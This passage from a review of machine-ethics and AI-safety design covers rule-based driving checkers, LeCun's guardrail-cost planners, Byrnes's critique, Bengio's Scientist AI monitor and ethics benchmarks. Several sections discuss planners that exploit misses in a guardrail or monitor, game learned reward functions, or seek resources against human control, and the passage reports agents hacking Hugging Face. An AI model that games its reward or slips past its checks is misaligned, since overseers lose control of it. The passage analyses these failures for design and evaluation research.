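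The actual collisions in the simulations are weaker evidence. Total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The test also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimizing risk from the car's point of view and from any other road user's.

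### Translating the Highway Code

Designers can start from traffic law rather than invent principles. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code. They left out those that make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the advice against tinted glasses, and wrote 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog. The program takes the car's beliefs and intentions as input and returns the actions that the Code requires ("must") or recommends ("should"), but the car still makes the decision.

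Some of this advice is easy to follow. If a car has left its fog lights on in clear weather, the advice is to turn them off. The same answer also requires the car to consider others, drive with care and attention, and not drive dangerously. Collenette and colleagues did not try to define consideration, a task they regard as significantly difficult.

Collenette and colleagues then compared two simulated cars. One followed all the advice, while the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules. The second car stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They judged that its driving was strictly legal but would fail a driving test. However, the Code also makes consideration a legal requirement. The second car could disregard it because the program included the word without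 defining what it required. The first car made up for much of this omission by following the more specific "should" rules.

Other researchers translating traffic rules into formal language met the same difficulty. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset, but they describe traffic rules in general as "fuzzy and not well defined". *Mind the Gaps* (2025) identifies vagueness and open texture as the main problem in turning law into code. A term has open texture if the law leaves its application to new cases undecided. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) envisions a machine-readable Highway Code, which would help identify conflicting rules.

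Somebody has to set thresholds for a vague rule before it can be used. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) set them for the Highway Code's rules on suitable speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their program multiplies a base following distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If ice has a larger factor than fog, the program requires no more distance on an icy road in fog than in clear weather. Multiplying all the factors together would be stricter and just as compatible with a rule that tells drivers to allow for conditions.

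Dagda and colleagues used these rules to train a neural network that steers a car from camera images. The network first learned to imitate an automated expert. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for obeying the rules and penalised it for departing from the expert's actions. On about 3,600 new images from a simulator, the share of rule checks it passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%:

- **Priority:** the imitator never slowed down when it had to give way, while the best retrained version always did.
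- **Speed:** on icy roads, compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%. The imitator had done badly there because the expert it copied did not always follow the rules either.
- **Following distance:** on a scale from −1 to 1, the score rose only from 0.75 to about 0.80. Keeping a distance depends on what other vehicles do, and no single action achieves it.

The same program rewarded and graded the network, so these results show only that the network learned the team's version of the Code. The priority check, for instance, tests whether the car begins to slow down, not whether the pedestrian gets across. A second network supplied the facts about each scene, so if it confused pedestrians with red lights, the grades would also be wrong.

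### Who should set the numbers

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, argue that the public should help decide a car's goals. They object to driving systems that rely on deep learning alone, because nobody can inspect how such a system trades safety against convenience, or correct the trade-off directly. They propose keeping neural networks for perception but writing the car's ethical goals as a separate function. Developers would then be responsible for how well the car pursues its goals, and regulators for whether those goals are acceptable.

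The function would measure harm broadly, starting with a list of attributes that includes physical and psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. A varied sample of the public would rank these attributes in high-risk and low-risk situations, explain their choices and add anything missing. Regulators would check the result against the law, and the process would repeat as values changed. Gros and colleagues contrast this with the Moral Machine, a large online survey about unavoidable crashes, in which participants could not propose their own considerations.

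This is a proposal, and nobody has yet used such a function to drive a car. A ranking would also leave much undecided. People who all rank physical damage above legality might still disagree about whether a car should cross a solid line to reduce a cyclist's risk from 0.010 to 0.009.

Official requirements often leave such numbers open. A 2020 UN framework document, which Geisslinger and colleagues quote, says that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model such as RSS should contain, but does not set their values. ISO 26262, a standard for car electronics, deals with faults in hardware and software, but as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point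 out, a car without such faults can still crash because its program makes a bad decision.

A safety case could fill part of this gap. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) urges US regulators to base their approach on such cases. A company would set out its methods, chosen metrics and results, so regulators could at least question its choices.

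### Learned drivers with separate checkers

Companies now let neural networks do most of the driving and add a separate check on their output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that generates the car's path and an onboard "validation layer" that verifies it. Waymo does not say which rules the layer applies. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) reports that Waymo published the description after several deadly incidents involving pets.

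Waymo reports well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have. This is by far the largest body of real-world evidence here, but it reflects the safety of the whole car. Determining how many crashes the validation layer prevented would require comparing cars with and without it.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a learned driving model alongside a "classical safety stack" of conventional software for sensing, planning and control. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, the design currently supports advanced Level 2 driving, in which a person must keep watching the road, and is meant to support driverless operation later. In mid-2026, NVIDIA still listed the car's US launch with this system as due later that year.

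Published research supports such combinations, though mostly through simulations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, found that most public papers on learned driving report better test results but offer no formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need a way to monitor or limit the learned planner.

In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added hand-written limits on speed, position and timing to a learned parking system, and successful attempts rose from 327 to 375 out of 384. All the attempts took place in one simulated car park, and the team had set the limits to correct failures it had already observed. The rules also used exact positions from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate.

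Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues tested a more general checker in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026). It takes what the learned driver has detected and applies five rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. If a command breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The obstacle rule uses a simplified RSS formula that assumes the car does not accelerate during its response time. In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, this would reduce the minimum distance from 43 metres to 35.

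They compared the same driver with and without the guard on simulated routes with rare hazards. Some routes used familiar objects and layouts, and others presented the same hazards in unfamiliar forms:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

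The guard helped most where the driver's training was least reliable, partly because the guard also used radar, which detects solid objects that the camera system does not recognise. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the success rates without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves.

The guard caused delays because it can brake or limit steering but cannot plan another route. In one case, the learned driver planned a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command would have followed that path, so the guard stopped the car, which stayed there until the time ran out.

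## Planners with built-in costs and limits

Unlike the guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested, a planner that considers limits during its search can look for another route within them. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants to build general-purpose AI this way. He calls the approach objective-driven AI and proposes it as an alternative to large language models.

### A fixed cost and a learned critic

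LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its main parts:

- **Perception** turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts how that state will change, including in response to the machine's own actions.
- **The intrinsic cost** is a fixed function that scores how bad a state is at that moment. It can cover damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour.
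- **The critic** is a trainable network that predicts the intrinsic cost of later states.
- **The actor** searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated cost.

Written principles would go into the intrinsic cost, which LeCun wants to protect from training and outside interference. The critic has to learn because some costs arise later than the planner can simulate.

Winfield's consequence engine used a simulator that people had written, whereas LeCun's world model would learn mostly by watching video. The kind he prefers, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the video into an abstract representation and predicts how that will change, rather than predicting every pixel. A driver, for example, needs to anticipate what nearby cars will do, but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be.

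### One planning cycle

In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun divides the cost into a task cost, which measures the distance to the goal, and fixed guardrail costs for safety. Suppose the bridge robot has such a planner. It is six squares from its destination, a person is standing on the bridge ahead, and the planner looks five steps into the future:

1. Perception estimates where the robot and the person are.
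2. The actor proposes five actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
4. The cost module scores these predictions. The task cost is the number of squares left after the fifth step. The guardrail cost applies to every step, so a push on the second step counts even if the plan ends well.
5. The actor changes the actions to reduce the total, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until it stops finding improvements.
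6. The robot carries out only the first action, then starts again with new observations.

If C is the task cost, G is 1 for a state in which the robot pushes someone and 0 otherwise, and w is the penalty, the planner minimises

C(s₅) + w·(G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s₅)).

The critic would add an estimate of the costs after the fifth step. Engineers call this kind of repeated planning model predictive control.

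The formula treats the guardrail as a penalty, which the planner can trade against progress. A hard constraint instead removes every plan that breaks the rule:

| Plan | Squares left | Total cost if w = 4 | Allowed by a hard constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going and push the person | 1 | 5 | No |
| Wait two steps until the person leaves, then go | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Wait all five steps because the person stays | 6 | 6 | Yes |

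If the person is about to leave, both methods make the robot wait. If the person stays, the planner with the penalty chooses the push, because 5 is less than 6. The hard constraint rules out the push in both cases. But like an absolute limit on policies, it may leave nothing permitted, so designers have to supply a fallback such as braking. A hard constraint also gives less guidance to planners that improve a plan in small steps, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which small change would help.

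LeCun has described guardrails both as costs and as constraints. His slides add them to the costs that the planner minimises. But in a reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes, he wrote that the system "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints". That would require a hard constraint, or a penalty larger than anything the planner could gain from the task.

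### The case for safety by construction

LeCun argues that language models can't be made safe because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 2% and n = 200, this probability is less than 2%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Language models now write long proofs that pass automatic checks, so the calculation is a poor guide to what they can do.

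His other argument doesn't depend on this calculation. A language model's good behaviour comes from training, which may not carry over to a new request. An objective-driven system scores its plans against the guardrails each time it acts, so it cannot act without applying them. LeCun expects careful engineering to make such systems safe, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel. In his slides, he says that people already know how to design objectives for powerful entities, because they do so when they make laws.

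As with guaranteed safe AI, any safety guarantee for this architecture depends on the world model and on the guardrails as written, so it is weaker than the phrase "safe by construction" suggests. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes how to learn cost functions and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate.

LeCun would align AI with human aims by trial and error in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed the sandboxes in an interview and said the agents had done what people asked of them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, a planner that must fulfil its goal could fail in the same way when somebody words the goal badly, and his method would need much better sandboxes to find such mistakes.

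### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes as a seed round, the first stage of a start-up's financing. AMI Labs says its models will let machines plan actions "subject to safety guardrails" and promises open publications, but this is a statement of aims and includes no test results.

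EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that LeCun has said the company has prototypes with "some level of common sense". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 included a proof about what JEPA models aim to learn and evidence that current models are still brittle.

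The planning part has worked on physical robots. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints the abstract of V-JEPA 2, a June 2025 paper that predates the company. The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories used the model to pick up and place objects, with a picture of the desired result as the goal. The model had no training data from either laboratory. The experiments did not test whether a robot would respect a guardrail while pursuing its goal.

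### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to design such costs full-time, argues that LeCun has left out the hardest part (*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). He notes that the 2022 paper describes the intrinsic cost in a few phrases, suggesting that a machine might feel something like hunger, pain and curiosity, enjoy human company and praise, and find human pain unpleasant. He says nobody has shown how to write a cost function that gives strong reason to expect a capable machine to stay controllable or care about people.

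Some of the suggested drives could work against human control. If a hunger drive penalizes low battery charge and the world model predicts that people may not recharge the robot, a plan to get electricity without their permission scores well. Removing the hunger drive would not solve this problem, because control over resources helps with almost any goal.

The social drives are also hard to specify. Byrnes imagines a method in which people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it, and so on. The designers then train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, so that they thanked it constantly, might then get nearly perfect scores.

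The critic is a second source of error. It learns from the intrinsic costs of past situations but has to estimate the costs of plans unlike any of them. Suppose the bridge robot has often parked beside the bridge without harm, and it now considers parking across the only exit. The intrinsic cost will be high if somebody falls while trying to climb around it, but the critic was never trained on such a fall and may predict no cost. Keeping the intrinsic cost fixed doesn't correct this mistake before the robot acts.

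A reader objected that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the world model's representation, not from raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce one problem but would create others. People would have to label abstract numbers they can't interpret. The cost function would also be fixed while the representation it depends on keeps changing as the world model learns, so numbers that once indicated a person might later indicate something else.

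Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representation into text, and updating the world model so slowly that it barely changes over five years. Slow updates would give people time to check the model, but would give up much of the benefit of a machine that learns. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer response to Byrnes, proposes other changes to the architecture. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kindness, but he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the system.

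### Why search strains a guardrail

A planner makes any error in its guardrail more serious because it compares many plans and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Suppose a network that predicts harm misses 2% of forbidden plans, and its misses are independent. If the planner considers 200 forbidden plans, the network misses four on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If forbidden plans have lower costs than permitted ones, as shortcuts often do, the planner will choose a forbidden plan whenever the network misses one. The robot then starts on a forbidden plan in about 98% of planning cycles.

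This calculation has the same form as LeCun's about language models, with plans in place of tokens. To reduce the chance of a miss in a single planning cycle to 1%, the network could miss only about one forbidden plan in 20,000. The robot plans again after every action, so the risk recurs with each cycle.

Real misses are rarely independent. If the network fails to recognise one person in 50, it may misjudge all 200 plans for pushing that person and none of the plans for pushing anyone else. The chance of a miss would then be about 2% per person. However, a planner doesn't pick its 200 plans at random. When it adjusts a plan to lower the predicted harm, it may make the plan safer or move towards a case that the network misjudges. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that gets pleasure from watching happy people. It could discover that certain textures in a video raise the score far more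 than real happiness does.

The world model has a similar weakness. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In its example, a robot loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. The review concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe.

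A model can also predict well enough for its task but omit information that a guardrail needs. For example, it might represent that something is blocking the bridge without distinguishing a person from a crate. The robot's progress would be the same in either case, but the guardrail could not allow the robot to push a crate while forbidding it to push a person.

### Margins for uncertainty

One remedy is to penalise or exclude plans whose predicted results are uncertain. Wang and colleagues distinguish randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. Designers can estimate the second kind by measuring how much the predictions of several trained models differ, much as *bears* does for symbols.

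Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, and the planner subtracts twice the standard deviation of the models' predictions from their average:

| Plan | Average predicted distance | Standard deviation | Distance after the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 1.5 m | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Pass on the right | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.1 m |

Wang and colleagues list MOPO as a representative defence against prediction errors. It lowers the reward for actions whose results its world model predicts with high uncertainty. For the planning stage, they list SafeDreamer, which predicts safety costs separately from rewards and limits those costs.

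Conservative planning can also score each plan by its worst possible outcome under the model, an option included in LeCun's slides. Neither method helps with dangers that are missing from all the models, because the models may then all make nearly the same wrong prediction.

Caution about the unfamiliar can also limit learning. Byrnes considers a penalty on unusual plans promising, but thinks the obvious versions would prevent a machine from learning new things or doing research. Such a penalty would also work against the curiosity that LeCun wants to build in, which sends the machine into unfamiliar situations to improve its world model. A warehouse robot probably needs little curiosity, so margins suit it better than they suit the general-purpose machine LeCun has in mind.

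Designers can also reserve one check for the plan that the planner finally selects. Suppose a second network does this check and also misses 2% of forbidden plans, independently of the first network. If the robot stops whenever the second network objects, the chance of starting on a forbidden plan falls from 98% to about 2%. But if the planner may submit another plan after each rejection, the chance rises to about 8%, because the planner can try every plan that the first network missed.

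### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this checking role to Scientist AI, a system with no goals. One part of it generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause a specified harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people had set.

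The estimate should take into account every plausible theory, weighted by its probability:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the person on the bridge will stand still, in which case the robot's next move has a 0.1% risk of pushing them. There is a 10% chance that the person will step forward, which raises the risk to 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would therefore block the move. If the predictor used only the most likely theory, it would estimate the risk at 0.1%, and the guardrail would allow the move.

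A predictor could still influence events through its answers. An election forecast, for example, might change the result. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training objective independent of what happens in the real world, so it couldn't improve its score by changing events. They expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer, because it would get closer to the single correct solution to its training problem. More computing power would also let the agent it monitors search more plans, so the guardrail would have to improve faster than the search.

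LeCun and Bengio agree that language models are unsafe, but LeCun thinks the remedy is to give machines goals that they must fulfil, while Bengio and colleagues think goals are the source of the danger. Like LeCun, they compare writing goals to writing laws, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who would benefit from evading a law work hard to find its loopholes, and that a capable planner would do the same with a guardrail. Scientist AI still has part of this problem, because someone must specify which harms it should estimate and how much risk is acceptable.

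The 2025 paper is a research plan that makes its case without equations. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, to carry out the plan with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Fortune (2026) reported in January that LawZero was adding a board to help with decisions such as whom to work with and how to share the technology, because Bengio thinks even a safe method could be misused for political ends. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building. A useful test of the system would measure how often it misses forbidden actions that an agent has found by searching, since its miss rate on ordinary actions could be much lower.

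### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action, offers another way to combine goals and uncertainty in a planner. An agent has a model of what it expects to observe, including the outcomes it prefers, and chooses actions that minimise its expected free energy. This quantity increases with the risk of missing the preferred outcomes and with uncertainty about the state of the world. In NAEL, the design with a layer of deontic logic, Lerma and Peñaloza extend the sum to every agent i and to the environment:

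G = Σ E[Fᵢ] + F_env.

Lerma and Peñaloza's machine for dividing scarce water compares two plans. One gives 70% to the first community, 30% to the second and none to the wildlife sanctuary. The other gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. The machine chooses the second plan if that plan has the lower G. They don't calculate G for either plan, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it protects anyone.

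Lerma and Peñaloza's proposal also leaves unclear whether the norms are hard constraints or can be outweighed. In the general design, the logic layer first excludes actions that are likely to violate ethical principles. In the example, however, a lower G can justify a plan that conflicts with a short-term obligation, such as the obligation to give water to a community that had none the day before. The machine can also change the weights of its obligations as it learns, whereas LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed. Lerma and Peñaloza report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the calculations may be intractable in large applications and that formal guarantees of safety remain an open problem.

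## How the field tests its systems, and what the tests cover

Many researchers in machine ethics publish designs without experiments, as Lerma and Peñaloza did. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half of the top-down papers they examined contained no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers had one. They think the main reason for the missing evaluations may be that many proposals are never developed far enough to run.

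### What the surveys counted

Zhong and colleagues listed the papers from their survey in one table, recording where each system's ethics came from, how it made decisions, and which criterion and technique its designers used to evaluate it. They did not count talking readers through an example as an evaluation, so they recorded none for Hooker and Kim's paper, which explains its method through cases such as the ambulance driver's siren.

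The sample was meant to be representative, not exhaustive, and it focused on single machines. The published list of evaluations gives only examples, so readers can't use it to recompute the "nearly half" figure. That figure is good evidence that untested designs are common, but it isn't a measured rate for the whole field.

For an earlier survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. They accepted a paper if it described a system in enough detail for somebody to build it, so some of the 48 may never have been built. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each machine, but could not agree on four of the papers even after several rounds. If experts can't agree on which theory a machine implements, it is hard to say what a test of its ethics should check.

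Later surveys include Krah and Tröschel's *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, which covers papers published before 2024, examined the test settings themselves. Few teams used the same setting, so they mostly compared their agents with agents that had no ethics rather than with rival methods. Beating such an agent shows that the norms had some effect, but a simpler method might have done as well. One family of examples, in which several agents have to share resources fairly, had become widely used. The litter game appeared in four papers, all by one team. The reviewers found it difficult to see what was specifically ethical about the task in many grid worlds with forbidden squares.

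Zhong and colleagues found no standard measure of ethical performance. Designers usually test a system against the standard they started from, whether that is a set of rules or people's judgements. Such tests can detect when a system fails to meet that standard, but they are unlikely to show that the designers chose the wrong one.

### What each kind of test can show

**Proof** covers every case in a model. Researchers usually use it to check a program's choices, but they can also use it to test the program's specification. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) sets out eight requirements drawn from moral philosophy and intuition, including that obligations never contradict each other. It then checks three formal versions of Kant's universal-law test against them. A naive version meets none of the requirements, another meets two, and the paper's own version meets all eight. The last result is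 weaker than it looks, because the author used the same requirements to guide the work on that version.

A proof can also hold because its condition never arises. Suppose somebody proves that the bridge robot starts a rescue whenever it believes a person is drowning. The proof still holds if the camera is broken and the robot never forms that belief.

**Counting violations in simulation** shows how often an agent breaks a norm and, if researchers also report its task score, how much obeying the norm reduces its performance. A robot that never moves commits no violations, so the count means little without the number of chances the robot had to break the norm. That number also limits how low a violation rate the test can establish. If the robot meets 100 people and pushes none, its true rate of pushing could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

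**Trials on physical robots** add delays, imprecise movement and other moving bodies. The e-puck trials, for example, showed the robot dithering between two rescues. But a laboratory can provide aids that a robot wouldn't have outside, such as the e-pucks' tracking system, so a robot could pass every trial and still be unable to recognise a person in the street.

**Agreement with experts** is the basis of the Andersons' "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes. A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. But a machine that agrees on 97 of 100 dilemmas may still disagree on the three in which somebody dies. The test also covers only answers, so GenEth's 88% agreement doesn't show that a robot would carry out GenEth's recommendations.

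**Agreement with the public** is tested in a similar way, using a survey instead of experts. Loreggia and colleagues compared their system's decisions with those of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A system that agrees with the people surveyed can still fail elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues note that learned systems rely mostly on scenarios written in English and judged by people from English-speaking backgrounds. A care robot that passed such a test might still offend a family with different customs about privacy or telling patients bad news.

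### Shared environments and tools

Researchers have built several tools to make results easier to compare. Ethical Smart Grid, which Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas released in 2023, is an open-source simulator of a neighbourhood's electricity supply. Its agents represent residents who use and distribute energy, and the ethical questions include how equally they share the resulting comfort. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, by Chaput and colleagues, tested two learning algorithms on the same kind of task. The algorithms adapted when the researchers changed the reward that represented the ethics, and they outperformed standard algorithms.

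The simulator is designed for reinforcement learning and suits rule-based programs less well. An agent that chose how much energy to use and how much to buy, each from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one, would have just over a million possible actions (1,001²), compared with two in the trolley program of Berreby and colleagues.

Akintunde and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework that generates test cases for ethical agents, analyses the results, and learns a model of an ethical theory, which it can adjust after feedback. A generator can produce situations the designers did not think of, but somebody still has to supply the right verdicts.

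Bjørgen and colleagues (2018) published an open repository of dilemmas, both as a benchmark and as a source of examples for people writing rules. Such collections need upkeep, and the DilemmaZ database, to which researchers contributed cases, is now defunct. In one of its dilemmas, a smart home detects somebody smoking marijuana and can alert the adults, call the police or do nothing. The database described its cases only in ordinary language, so each team would have had to formalize them itself, and two programs could have ended up solving different versions of the same dilemma.

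Zhong and colleagues report that many of these tools are not yet popular. They describe wider use mostly for datasets for testing language models.

Two newer tools help researchers find revealing situations. The first, *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses one statistical model for the measurable results of a scenario and another for how stakeholders judge those results, then uses both to choose the next scenario to test. In two applications, it did better than other ways of choosing tests, but the comparison did not test ethical agents against each other.

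*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates follow-up versions of existing traffic scenarios and runs both in a simulator. In one scenario, the driving system hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. This doesn't show that the system ranked the boar above the pedestrian, because it may have swerved to that side regardless of what was there. Swapping the pedestrian and the boar would help to distinguish these explanations.

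### A benchmark with ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. An agent has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals or robots, and it can pull levers or push bystanders. The benchmark keeps the task reward separate from the moral score, which depends on a ranked list of norms.

In one scenario, the agent can let five people die, flip a switch so that three die, or push one bystander to their death. Suppose the ranking puts "do not harm anyone by pushing them" above "minimise deaths". If M₁ and M₂ are the agent's scores on these two norms, from 0 to 1, its overall score is (200·M₁ + M₂) / 201:

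| Action | Deaths | M₁ (no pushing) | M₂ (few deaths) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

The scores follow the ranking, but an agent that lets five people die gets 99.5% of the maximum, and saving two of them adds only 0.002. Only the scores for each norm, which Rosen and colleagues also report, show whether an agent saves people.

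They trained four agents. One learned only from the task reward, and another had a moral cost subtracted from its reward. The other two had a cap on the moral cost. One of these enforced the cap with the Lagrangian method, and the other used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each training update can change the policy. A fifth agent acted at random. The agent with the subtracted cost scored highest in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. The Lagrangian agent scored below the random one in 13 of the 14.

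In two scenarios involving self-sacrifice, the random agent beat both capped agents. In one of them it scored 0.955, against 0.849 for CPO and 0.625 for the Lagrangian agent. The ranking there put avoiding personal harm above reducing total harm, and an agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anybody. Without the random agent for comparison, CPO's 0.849 might have looked like moral competence.

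MoralityGym compares ways of training agents on written norms, so it can't settle whether explicit rules work better than learned ethics. None of the agents reasoned with rules or had a shield. Although their norms have a strict order, Rosen and colleagues also left out learning under strict priority, which they describe as under-tested. The agents received the exact position and type of every character, so the results don't cover errors of perception.

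### Explicit, learned and mixed agents

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue for combining written principles with learning. They point out that written rules can conflict and may miss preferences that people find hard to put into words. Learned behaviour comes without guarantees and takes a lot of experience to acquire. A learning agent may also exploit flaws in its reward, and somebody may tamper with its training data. They therefore want people to state the principles and agents to learn how to act on them.

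The argument is plausible, but a hybrid can also inherit both sets of weaknesses. Its designers may write the wrong principle, and training may fail to find a policy that follows it. Tennant and colleagues support their case with four groups of existing work, two of which concern language models. The other two are the normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues tested on *Pac-Man*, and agents with moral rewards in games where individual and shared interests conflict. They say these four cover almost all the work that existed in this area. The case studies show that hybrids can work, but they don't compare hybrids with purely explicit and purely learned agents on the same task.

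Direct comparisons of any kind are rare. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) compares a reinforcement learner with and without an "artificial conscience". The learner with the conscience was more moral overall and in ten separate categories, but it did worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing, which an overall score would have hidden. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) tested three ethical algorithms in ten simulated situations, mainly to measure how long they took to run. Dargasz's comparison of a reason-based robot with a reward-weighted one comes closest to what is needed, but both robots learned how to move by trial and error.

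### A test that would separate them

A fuller test could use the bridge world and three main agents. The explicit agent would have ranked rules and a hand-written planner. The learned agent would get its ethics only from judged examples, and the mixed agent would combine a trained policy with a filter built from the rules. An agent trained only to deliver packages and one that moves at random would serve as controls. Each team would get the same computing time and the same number of hours with ethicists, since a rule can take a minute to write while thousands of examples take weeks to judge. The test would have four stages:

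| Stage | What changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Nothing | Deliveries, and violations per opportunity |
| New environment | The bridge moves, and people fall in elsewhere | The same, before and after retraining |
| New norm | Robots must stay off the bridge while anyone is on it | Work, training time and violations until the agent complies |
| Poor perception | A shared detector misses 2% of people, then 10% | Violations in the simulator's true record |

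The last stage has to use the simulator's record because an agent's own log would leave out the people it failed to detect. A separate team should choose the changes and keep them secret until the agents are ready. Each agent needs about 1,140 opportunities to break the norm for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

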